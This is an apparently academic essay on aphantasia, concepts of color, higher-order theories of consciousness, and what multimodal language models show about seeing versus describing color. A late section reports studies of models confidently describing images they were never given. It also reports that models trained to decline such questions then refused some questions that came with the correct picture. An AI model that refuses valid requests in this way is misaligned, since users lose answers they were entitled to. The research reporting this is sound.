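People with aphantasia can see that a tomato is red, but they cannot picture it when they close their eyes. By contrast, a woman who goes blind at thirty may still be able to picture a red tomato. Most people with aphantasia have had it all their lives, though brain injury or psychiatric illness can also cause it. People born blind have never seen red and cannot picture it either. Because people with aphantasia have seen colors but cannot picture them, they can help to show whether seeing a color or being able to picture it matters for having a concept of it.

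In 1880, the scientist Francis Galton asked people how clearly they could picture their breakfast table. Some, often men of science, protested that they had no mental imagery. Galton compared them to a color-blind man who has not discovered his defect. Psychologists paid little attention to the condition until 2015, when Adam Zeman and his colleagues named it aphantasia.

### How researchers measure imagery

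The standard measure of visual imagery is the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which asks people to picture 16 scenes, such as a rising sun, and rate each image from 1 ("no image at all") to 5 (as vivid as seeing). Totals run from 16 to 80, and the average is about 55 to 60. Zeman (2024), in *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia*, reports that about 1 percent of people have the lowest possible score and 2 to 6 percent score 32 or less. Estimates of aphantasia's prevalence therefore depend largely on the cutoff score researchers choose.

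People with low scores may have the same imagery as others and only describe it more modestly. In *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022) used two tests that depend less on description. The first relies on binocular rivalry, in which people shown a different pattern in each eye usually see one pattern at a time instead of a mixture. Participants imagined a red or a green pattern for six seconds, then briefly looked at a red pattern with one eye and a green one with the other. People with imagery tend to see the color they have just imagined, but this effect is almost absent in people with aphantasia.

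The second test measured pupils, which shrink in bright light. Participants looked at bright or dark triangles and later imagined them. When 42 people from the general population imagined the triangles, their pupils were smaller on average for the bright ones than for the dark ones. The pupils of 18 people with aphantasia reacted normally to the real triangles but showed no sign of reacting to the imagined ones. The test is better at separating groups than individuals, because 4 of the 42 failed to show the effect and 7 of the 18 showed at least some difference in the usual direction.

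People with aphantasia can still have visual experiences without visual input. Of the first 21 people Zeman's group described, 17 said they dreamed visually.

### What people with aphantasia know and remember

People with aphantasia know a good deal about colors they cannot picture. In *Probing the unimaginable*, Liu and Bartolomeo (2023) tested 44 people with aphantasia and 73 with typical or unusually vivid imagery. Participants answered questions such as whether strawberries or cherries are a darker red. Those with aphantasia were as accurate as the others, though slower on questions about color.

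In the experiments described earlier, only about half of the blind participants called bananas yellow. People with aphantasia can answer such questions without a mental image, so blind people's difficulty probably comes from never having seen bananas rather than from having no image to consult.

It is less clear how people with aphantasia store what they have seen. In a later brain-imaging study, *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), eight of the ten participants with aphantasia said they divided a picture into parts, labeled them and then recalled the labels. But no one could tell from the label "red" which of two red fruits is darker. The participants must have used finer labels for the shades, or kept some visual information that they could not put into words.

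*Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both kinds of storage. The researchers showed people two pictures, told them which one to keep in mind, and then asked whether a test picture was exactly the same as that one. People with and without imagery did equally well. The researchers also compared brain activity with the two halves of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. In several brain regions, similarities between activity patterns followed those in the half that processes text, whether or not people had imagery. In one region on the left side of the brain, they followed those in the half that processes images, and this pattern was linked to having imagery.

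Drawing gives a more direct view of what people remember. Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing*, showed three photographs of rooms, for ten seconds each, to 61 people with aphantasia and 52 with typical imagery. Participants drew the rooms from memory, and later copied the photographs while looking at them:

| | Aphantasia | Typical imagery |
|---|---|---|
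| Objects per drawing, from memory | 4.98 | 6.32 |
| Objects per drawing, copied | 20.07 | 18.00 |
| Drawings with any color, from memory | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Drawings with any color, copied | 39.4% | 46.2% |
| Drawings with written labels, from memory | 29.6% | 16.0% |

The differences in the copied drawings could easily be due to chance, so the differences in the memory drawings do not come from poor eyesight or poor drawing. Participants with aphantasia placed the objects they remembered as accurately as the others did, and added fewer objects that had not been there. Both groups also recognized nearly all the photographs. But the participants with aphantasia spent 71 seconds on each memory drawing, compared with 119 for the others, so they may have left objects uncolored because they tried less hard or saw less point in adding color, rather than because they had forgotten the colors.

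### Thinking about red without an image

Some theories of phenomenal concepts hold that people think about the experience of seeing red by using a sample of it, either a current experience or a mental image. Suppose that Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, has aphantasia. She comes out, looks at a red rose and then closes her eyes. If every thought using the phenomenal concept had to contain a sample, she would have the concept only while she was seeing red. Yet with her eyes closed she can remember having seen red, and she will recognize it when she sees it again.

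A defender of these theories could say that Mary thinks with a different concept while her eyes are closed, such as "the experience I had when I looked at the rose". The experiments don't exclude this, because knowing that cherries are darker than strawberries requires the concept of red, and nobody has tested whether people with aphantasia think about *seeing* red as other people do. Alternatively, an image that Mary is unaware of might serve as the sample, but these theories would then depend on whether such images exist.

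Papineau's later theory fits aphantasia more easily. It requires a stored sensory template, and people who recognize colors and photographs presumably have one, even if they can never activate it by imagining. Aphantasia would be a problem for the theory only if the template also had to be active whenever someone thought about the experience.

Aphantasia also separates the ability to imagine a color from the ability to recognize it, which philosophers often mention together. After lightning rearranges her brain, Dennett's Swamp Mary can both imagine red and recognize it, while someone with aphantasia can only recognize it. Yet a man with aphantasia who is looking at a ripe tomato seems to know what seeing red is like, even though he won't be able to picture it later. Recognition therefore seems to be enough for at least some of this knowledge, and people born blind lack recognition as well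 as imagery.

People with aphantasia do resemble people born blind in another way. Many discover only as adults that their experience differs from other people's, after decades of hearing and using phrases such as "picture it" and "the mind's eye". Often they had not realized that other people have something like a visual experience when asked to picture something. They understood enough to take part in conversation, but their conception of picturing was thin or mistaken, and when they learned more, they concluded that they had been wrong about other people. Burge's patient reacted similarly when his doctor corrected him about arthritis. These cases support the view that a speaker can share a concept of an experience without having had it, but they also show that fluent conversation can hide a large difference in what people take the words to describe.

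### A lack of imagery or a lack of awareness?

People with aphantasia may have no images, or they may have images that they are not aware of. Zeman also considers that they may have ordinary images but describe them differently, or may fail to notice experiences they are having. The results on pupil responses and binocular rivalry make these last two unlikely as general explanations, since people with ordinary images should show the ordinary effects.

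In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (2025), Chang, Zhang and colleagues scanned people with and without aphantasia who were looking at patterns or trying to imagine them. The researchers then tested whether they could identify each pattern from activity in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. This method, called decoding, worked equally well for imagined patterns in both groups.

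*Mind blindness decoded* (University of New South Wales, 2025) presented the result as evidence of unconscious images, but two further findings make this doubtful. In people with imagery, the activity during imagining resembled the activity during seeing closely enough that the researchers could use one to decode the other, but this didn't work in people with aphantasia. Also, each half of the visual cortex normally handles the opposite half of the visual field, but in people with aphantasia the informative activity was on the same side as the pattern they were trying to imagine.

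Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, argue that activity so unlike perception is not imagery. Decoding requires only that activity differ reliably between tasks, and attention or a silent verbal label might cause that difference. Chang and colleagues describe the activity as containing "less or transformed sensory information". Their result shows that activity in the visual cortex reflects what people are trying to imagine, but it is weak evidence that this activity is an image.

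Michel, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, still think the case for unconscious images is strong. They compare aphantasia to blindsight, in which patients deny seeing things but can guess accurately about them. People with aphantasia can often tell whether two shapes match when one has been turned, and like other people, they take longer the further it has been turned, as one would expect if they were rotating an image. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (2024), researchers used activity in the visual cortex to reconstruct the pictures people were holding in mind, and this worked equally well for strong and weak imagers. Michel and colleagues also note that people with aphantasia mention fewer details when they freely describe a memory, but do well when they have to choose between answers. Patients with blindsight likewise do better when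 an experimenter makes them guess.

If there are unconscious images, they should affect pupil size and binocular rivalry. Michel and colleagues suggest that participants with aphantasia may not have tried to form any images, since the instruction probably seemed impossible to follow. Phillips (2025), in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, replies that the pupil study contains evidence of effort. Pupils also widen with effort, and participants with aphantasia had wider pupils when asked to imagine four triangles than when asked to imagine one.

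Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026), in *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, object to comparing aphantasia with blindsight. Patients with blindsight usually feel that they are guessing, whereas people with aphantasia say that they "just know" that spinach is darker than lettuce. They are aware of the fact without having an image of it. This is a real difference, but Michel and colleagues could reply that an unconscious image supplied the conscious knowledge.

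Phillips explains the results without unconscious images. He proposes that people with aphantasia often lack imagery of how objects look, including their color and brightness, but keep spatial imagery of where things are and how they are arranged. This would explain why their drawings had less color but accurate positions, and why they can rotate shapes but don't respond to imagined brightness. It also fits their own reports, as they score about as high as other people on questions about spatial imagery. Phillips attributes their answers about color mostly to general knowledge. They can know that spinach is the darker of two vegetables without picturing either. His explanation covers the results more fully than the others, though the right explanation may differ from person to person.

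### What higher-order thought theory predicts

If people with aphantasia have unconscious images of red, higher-order thought theory can describe their condition simply. The image is a target state, but they have no suitable thought about being in it. This is the reverse of an empty higher-order thought, which has no target. But the theory does not yet explain why the thought is missing. These people consciously see red, so according to the theory they already have the concept of seeing red and regularly use it in higher-order thoughts. Liu and colleagues found a possible cause in brain scans. When people with aphantasia tried to visualize, their visual areas were active much as other people's were, but one region involved in imagery was less closely connected with frontal and parietal areas. If higher-order thoughts depend on those areas, the thoughts might fail to form. The study had only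 ten people in each group, so the finding needs to be replicated.

If people with aphantasia have no images of color at all, the theory and nearly all its rivals predict that they will not consciously picture red. Aphantasia would then give no reason to prefer one of these theories over another.

Versions of higher-order thought theory differ about what would happen if someone with aphantasia began to have the thought "I am picturing red" with no sense of having inferred it. On Rosenthal's version, it would seem to her that she was picturing red whether or not she had an image. On versions that require the image to cause the thought, it would seem that way to her only if she had unconscious images. Nobody knows how to produce such a thought, and Zeman notes that learning to visualize seems difficult for people with aphantasia.

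The best evidence for higher-order thought theory would be a mental image that produced the same activity in the visual cortex as a conscious image and helped the person solve problems, yet went unnoticed. Such an image would be hard to explain with theories that explain consciousness by a state's effects on reasoning and behavior. The activity that Chang and colleagues found does not fit this description. Rosenthal defines the mental quality of seeing red by its role in telling red things from others, and there is little reason to attribute that quality to brain activity that does not resemble that of seeing.

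### Solving imagery tasks with words

Psychologists often treat success on certain tasks as a sign that someone has formed a mental image. One such task, from 1989, asks people to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave language models 60 puzzles of this kind. Of these, 48 were new, so the models could not have memorized most of the answers. They also tested 100 people, who listened to the instructions and were not allowed to draw. The researchers and independent raters scored how well each answer fitted the final shape, from 1 to 5.

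| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| People | 2.85 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL (text and images) | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (text-only) | 1.58 |

The two best models beat the average person. GPT-5 did much better when it could write out more reasoning before answering, which suggests that it solved the puzzles at least partly in words. Letting a model draw each step did not help, and OpenAI's o3 scored lower with drawing (2.77) than without it (3.13). People with more vivid imagery did no better than the rest, and the only participant with the lowest possible imagery score came fifth out of 100.

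Given these results, success on the task is poor evidence of conscious imagery in people or models. The results do not show that training on text alone is enough to do well on it, because the models that beat people were also trained on images. McCarty and Morales leave open whether such models reason purely in words, use visual information converted into a language-like form, or have something closer to pictures. Qwen 3, which had no training on images, did worst of all the models. But Qwen 3 VL, which was trained on images, did not do significantly better, so the lack of images may not have been the main reason Qwen 3 did poorly.

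The puzzles also concern only shape and position, which are much easier to put into words than color. A person born blind can learn the shapes of a D and an umbrella by touch, and a model can describe a D as a straight line joined to a curve and work out what happens when it turns. A color puzzle could ask which color results from making orange slightly redder and much darker. A model or a person born blind could answer correctly from what they know about how colors are related, but the answer would be a name or a position in the color space, without a picture of the shade.

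## What changes when a model trained on text is given images?

A model can learn a good deal about red from text alone. Developers can then connect it to a source of images, sometimes without changing anything it learned from text. Researchers can't control this sequence as closely in a person, so they can use these models to test whether a color concept learned from words applies to what a speaker later sees.

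### How a language model takes in a picture

In the usual design, an image encoder, a separate network trained on pictures, divides a picture into a grid and represents each square as a vector. A small trained layer converts these vectors to the length of the language model's word vectors. The language model receives the converted vectors, followed by the words of a question, and predicts the next word as it does with text alone. The converted vectors need not match any actual word. For example, the vector for part of a sunset might fall between those for "red", "orange" and "sky". *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) describes an early system with this design.

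Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, used about the simplest layer possible, which multiplies each vector by a table of weights W:

**e** = W · **v**

In one version, **v** is the 3,072 numbers that the encoder CLIP produces for one square, and **e** is the 4,096 numbers that the text-only model GPT-J accepts in place of a word. The grid has 12 × 12 squares, so GPT-J receives a picture as if it were 144 words. The researchers trained only W, using pictures with captions and adjusting W to make the words of each caption more probable. W has about 12.6 million weights and GPT-J has six billion, so nearly everything the system had learned about language came from text.

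Developers usually train more than this layer. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) first trained the layer on a million captioned pictures. They then trained the language model too, on 3.5 million examples, more than half of which included pictures. After the second step, the model's use of "red" no longer depends on text alone.

Other developers train a single network on text and pictures together from the start. Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, converts pictures into codes from a fixed list and learns to predict words and picture codes in one sequence. Such a model resembles a sighted child, who hears "red" while looking at red things. It never has a concept of red learned only from text, so it cannot be used to study how such a concept changes when a model is first given images.

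### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux put a similar question to John Locke. Suppose a man born blind can tell a globe from a cube by touch, and then gains his sight. Could he tell which is which just by looking? Locke thought he could not.

Brogaard, Chomanski and Gatzia, in *Molyneux's Question and the Semantics of Seeing*, describe the best-known modern test, which Richard Held and his colleagues published in 2011. Held's team tested five patients aged 8 to 17 shortly after treatment for blindness from birth. The patients examined one shape and then picked its match from a pair. They were right 98 percent of the time when they felt all the shapes, and 92 percent when they saw them all. When they felt the first shape and had to pick its match by sight, they were right only 58 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their ability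 to match across the senses then developed quickly.

The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the patients saw each shape from only one angle and may not have been able to see it as a solid object. If so, they failed because their vision was limited, regardless of what they knew about shapes. Altieri (2015), in *Multimodal theories of recognition and their relation to Molyneux's question*, adds that failing the test would not show that someone lacks the concept. Most people know what a sphere is but could not recognize one from its echoes without practice.

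In an older case, some knowledge carried over. A man known as S.B., who lost his sight as a toddler and regained it at 52, could read capital letters by sight because he had learned them by touch. But he had expected a quarter moon to look like a slice of cake and was surprised to see a crescent.

Unlike shape, color can't be felt by touch. A newly sighted woman would have no earlier experience of red to match with what she saw, only what people had told her about how the colors are related. Like Marianna with her colored slides, she might work out from this which color was red, but she would first have to see the colors well enough to compare them. S.B.'s surgeon reported that S.B. could name some colors soon after his first operation. This is weak evidence, because S.B. had been able to see when he was very young.

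### From the word "red" to a red picture

Captions such as "a woman in a red dress" supplied the connection between pictures and color words, much as a friend might name the colors for a newly sighted person. The experiment is still informative because GPT-J itself could not change, so the layer could only map the pictures to places in GPT-J's existing vector space where GPT-J would already process them appropriately.

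Merullo and colleagues tried encoders that had received different amounts of help from language. BEIT had learned only from pictures, a version of ResNet from pictures sorted into named categories, and CLIP from pictures with captions. All of them passed on general visual properties, so that a system that got an animal wrong tended to name a similar one. They differed more on questions beginning "What color is the", which the system answered after four examples:

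| Source of the image vectors | Score on color questions |
|---|---|
| No image | 30.5% |
| Untrained network | 33.1% |
| BEIT | 28.9% |
| ResNet | 34.0% |
| CLIP | 40.3% |

GPT-J could answer nearly a third of the color questions without a picture, presumably because many things have a usual color. Only CLIP improved on this by much, and CLIP had already learned from captions that contain color words. BEIT's low score may have little to do with color, since GPT-J also did worse with BEIT than with no image on questions in general. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that a model can easily apply a concept of red learned from text to pictures from an encoder trained without language. But GPT-J is small by current standards, and a single table of weights may be too simple a way to connect it to an encoder.

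To test something closer to Molyneux's question, researchers could use an encoder trained only on pictures and remove every caption that mentions red or a shade of it. They could then check whether the layer, having learned where to put orange, purple and the other hues, also puts red pictures near the word "red". This would be a larger version of Hume's missing shade of blue. In the strictest version, researchers would use no captions and match pictures to words only by comparing the similarities among the pictures with the similarities among the words. Kawakita and colleagues' results suggest that this would mostly fail for a text-only model like GPT-3.5.

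Once the connection exists, a model can apply much of what it learned from text to pictures without further training. Han and colleagues trained more than a hundred language models on different mixtures of text before adding images. Models trained on more code, mathematics and science later did better on visual questions that require reasoning, with each of three image encoders. Text describing how things look, including their colors, also helped, but a small amount was enough. How well the models perceived what was in a picture depended more on the encoder and on training with pictures.

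None of Han and colleagues' tests isolated color, and some of the differences were small. In one comparison of 24 mixtures, average scores ranged only from 30.7 to 32.7 percent. Still, the pattern is what one would expect of a person who gained her sight. Once told that a flower was red, she could immediately infer that its color was closer to orange than to green, but she would need longer to learn to recognize red for herself.

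*Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) compared what language and vision contribute to recognizing objects. GPT-4V sorted photographs into 86 categories with 90.1 percent accuracy. GPT-4 received only the tags people had attached to the photographs online, plus three examples for each category, and scored 69.8 percent. When the researchers replaced the category names with invented words, which made GPT-4's existing knowledge less useful, its score fell to 37 percent.

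These results show how far knowledge and reasoning can go without a picture, but they still depended on human sight, because people who had seen the photographs wrote the tags. The tags for one necklace included "teal" and "light blue". GPT-4 was like a blind woman who asks a friend what is on the table and works out the rest. It may also have been trained on images.

### Naming colors and telling them apart

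In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed plain color patches to six multimodal models with seven to nine billion parameters. For 111 typical examples of the basic colors, the models gave the same name as people 83 to 100 percent of the time. On a full set of 330 patches, they matched a formula fitted to human color naming only 64 to 83 percent of the time. The full set includes in-between colors, which people also disagree about more.

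When the models could use any color name, one called a wide range of blues "blue", while another distinguished "light blue" from "dark blue". Naming depended on the language model as well as on the visual part of the system. So a model that uses one name for twenty blues might still be able to tell them apart, as a person with few color words can.

Rosenthal's standard for mental qualities depends on what a perceiver can tell apart, not on what she can name. A multimodal model's image vectors are better candidates for states with such qualities than anything in a text-only model, because they vary with the colors in a picture and the model can use them to answer questions about those colors. Applying the standard would require finding the smallest differences the model can detect.

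Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, compared about 50 image encoders with human color discrimination. They sampled 500 colors around each of 18 reference colors, of which people can distinguish only half from the reference. For each encoder, they took the 250 colors whose vectors were closest to the reference color's and compared them with the 250 that people can't distinguish from it. The score was the number of colors in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so a perfect match with human vision would score 1. The best encoder scored about .22.

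This score is hard to interpret. If someone picked 250 of the colors at random, about 125 would be among those that people cannot distinguish from the first, which gives

125 / (250 + 250 − 125) = .33

Every encoder therefore did worse than chance, if the method is as Ehab and colleagues describe it. That is hard to believe, because these networks place similar colors near each other. The method also always selects 250 colors, so it can show the directions in which an encoder is most sensitive, but not the smallest difference it can detect.

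A better test would measure the model's just noticeable differences the way psychologists measure people's, by showing it pairs of color patches and asking whether they are the same. The test would have to use the whole model's answers, not the encoder's output, because almost any change to a patch alters that output slightly, and the model can't tell two colors apart if the difference never affects its answers. The colors would also have to be shown as pictures, since a model given color codes could compare the digits.

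Even a complete set of thresholds would not show whether the model has mental qualities. The color meter in the tomato-packing plant also distinguishes red from orange, and hardly anyone thinks it has mental qualities. For Rosenthal, these qualities are properties of *mental* states, so anyone who attributes them to the model would first have to argue that it perceives anything. That argument would be stronger for a model that used color to find objects, track them and correct its mistakes than for one that only named the colors of patches.

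### How things look and how they are

People can know that two gray squares are the same shade and still see one as lighter. A model that reported its own visual states might also distinguish how things are from how they look. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) tested for this distinction with fake illusions. In one well-known illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In the fake version, the circles really are unequal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 usually answered that these circles were the same size, which is correct only for the original illusion. The most common answer among the 52 human participants was correct for every fake illusion.

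Newer models rely less on recognizing the figure. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without letting them reason first. In one of the illusions, color contrast, identical patches look different against different backgrounds. Watanabe also reversed each illusion. For color contrast, the reversal should make the other patch seem to have more of the color, and a third version removed the backgrounds.

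In three of the four settings, whenever a model picked one patch in the color illusion, it picked the one people would be expected to pick. Haiku without reasoning consistently picked the other. Across all the illusions, the models rarely gave the illusory answer when Watanabe asked how things *are*, but usually did when he asked how they *look*, even after he told them the truth. They could also detect real differences, and usually chose the lighter gray when it was 10 percent lighter than the other.

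This resembles what people do, but Watanabe concedes that the models may just have learned how people describe such pictures. For five of the illusions, the models gave the illusory answer even when he had removed what causes the illusion. The color results are harder to explain this way, because the answers changed accordingly when he reversed the backgrounds. But a model could do that by applying a textbook rule, such as that a gray patch on green looks reddish. And even if its visual processing does exaggerate the contrast, "this patch looks redder" could be a report about the patch, whereas higher-order thought theory requires a thought about the state the patch produces.

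### Does the picture cause the report?

A multimodal model can write "I see a red car" without being given a picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about missing pictures. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60 percent of the time. Four models also kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on six standard tests of visual understanding when the images were removed.

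These descriptions resemble empty higher-order thoughts, which have no target state, but the resemblance may be only verbal. A question such as "What color is the car in this picture?" implies that there is a picture, and in the training text a description normally follows. The model can produce such a description without representing itself as seeing anything.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training allows this. Training penalizes a model according to how improbable it considered the right answer. For the best possible model that ignores the picture, the extra penalty is

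H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H(A | Q) is how uncertain the answer A is when one knows only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is how uncertain it is when one also has the picture V. Suppose bananas are yellow in 90 percent of training pictures and green in the rest, and that the picture always settles the matter. Ignoring it then costs

−.9 · log₂(.9) − .1 · log₂(.1) = .47 bits

If a car is equally likely to be any of eight colors, predicting its color without the picture gives a loss of 3 bits. Training therefore rewards using the picture much more for cars than for bananas. It also doesn't teach the model what to do when the picture is missing.

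Ahmed and colleagues supplied that practice by pairing each question separately with the right picture, a blank one and two wrong ones, and training the model to answer only when the picture was right. Before training, 45 to 88 percent of answers to questions with blank or wrong pictures treated the picture as the right one, depending on the model. After training, 3 to 18 percent did. However, the models also began to decline some questions shown with the right picture. One model did so 3.5 to 25 percent of the time, depending on the training run.

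In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that unsupported answers arise in two ways. Sometimes a model answers from the wording alone, and sometimes it forms a false internal picture. They found that a model's internal activity partly predicts which answers it would also have given without the image. Such an answer may still have come from the image, since someone who can guess that a banana is yellow can also see that it is. They found no trace of the difference between these answers and others in the image encoder or the connecting layer, so any false picture apparently forms in the language model. They leave it to future work to show that such a picture causes the answer.

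Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when they told it the picture was missing and asked it to guess. They take this to mean that guessing and describing an imagined picture are different modes of operation. But the instruction may just have made the model more cautious.

A researcher could test whether a particular "I see red" depends on the picture by showing the model, for example, the same car in red, in green and not at all. A more direct test would swap the image vectors inside the model, much as researchers have injected patterns for concepts such as "bread". If the report then changed from "red" to "green", the image state would have caused the change. This would not show that the report was *about* that state, because "The car is red" would change too, and that sentence is about the car rather than about seeing. The report would come closer to what higher-order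 thought theory requires if the model could also identify, without a hint in the question, whether it was answering from a picture or from what cars are usually like.

### What higher-order theories would look for

Keeping track of where an answer comes from is close to one of the indicators of consciousness that Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues drew up in 2023 and discussed again in 2025. They took 14 properties from several scientific theories and proposed checking AI systems for them. A system that has more of the properties is a better candidate for consciousness, provided that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Four of the properties come from higher-order theories:

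| Indicator | Does a typical multimodal model have it? |
|---|---|
| Perception that is noisy, generates its own content, or responds to expectations | Partly |
| Monitoring that tells reliable perceptual states from noise | Doubtful |
| Beliefs and actions that depend on this monitoring | Doubtful |
| Sparse and smooth coding that produces a quality space | Smooth at least in part |

The first indicator is fairly easy to meet if some noise is enough, but harder if expectations must shape perception. In the models that Ben-Levi and colleagues tested, the picture comes before the question and each vector can draw only on earlier ones, so the question cannot change how the model represents the picture. The fourth indicator concerns whether coding is smooth, meaning that similar colors produce similar activity, and sparse, meaning that each color activates only a few units. Ehab and colleagues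 found that encoders varied in how smoothly they represented small changes of color, but did not test for sparseness.

The second indicator comes from a theory associated with Hakwan Lau, which holds that a perception becomes conscious when a mechanism in the brain classifies it as a reliable sign of the world rather than noise or imagination. Models that describe pictures they were never given seem either to lack such a mechanism or not to use it. Ahmed and colleagues' training makes them behave more as if they had one, but they may only have learned to recognize blank and mismatched pictures. A better test would add noise to the image vectors themselves and check whether the model's confidence about the color fell as the noise increased, rather than depending only on how hard the question sounded.

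The third indicator requires the model to act on the result, for example by asking for another picture or withdrawing a claim about the car. Models that work as agents can do both, but they may do so because of a user's complaint or an error message rather than because they have monitored their own perception.

A model could have all four properties and still not meet Rosenthal's requirement, because it would also have to think that it is itself seeing red. On Lau's theory, the mechanism that classifies a perception can work automatically, and the person needs no concept of seeing. Images give a model states that a thought about seeing red could refer to, and a text-only model probably lacks such states. But even a model given images may get its concept of seeing mainly from what people have written about their own sight.
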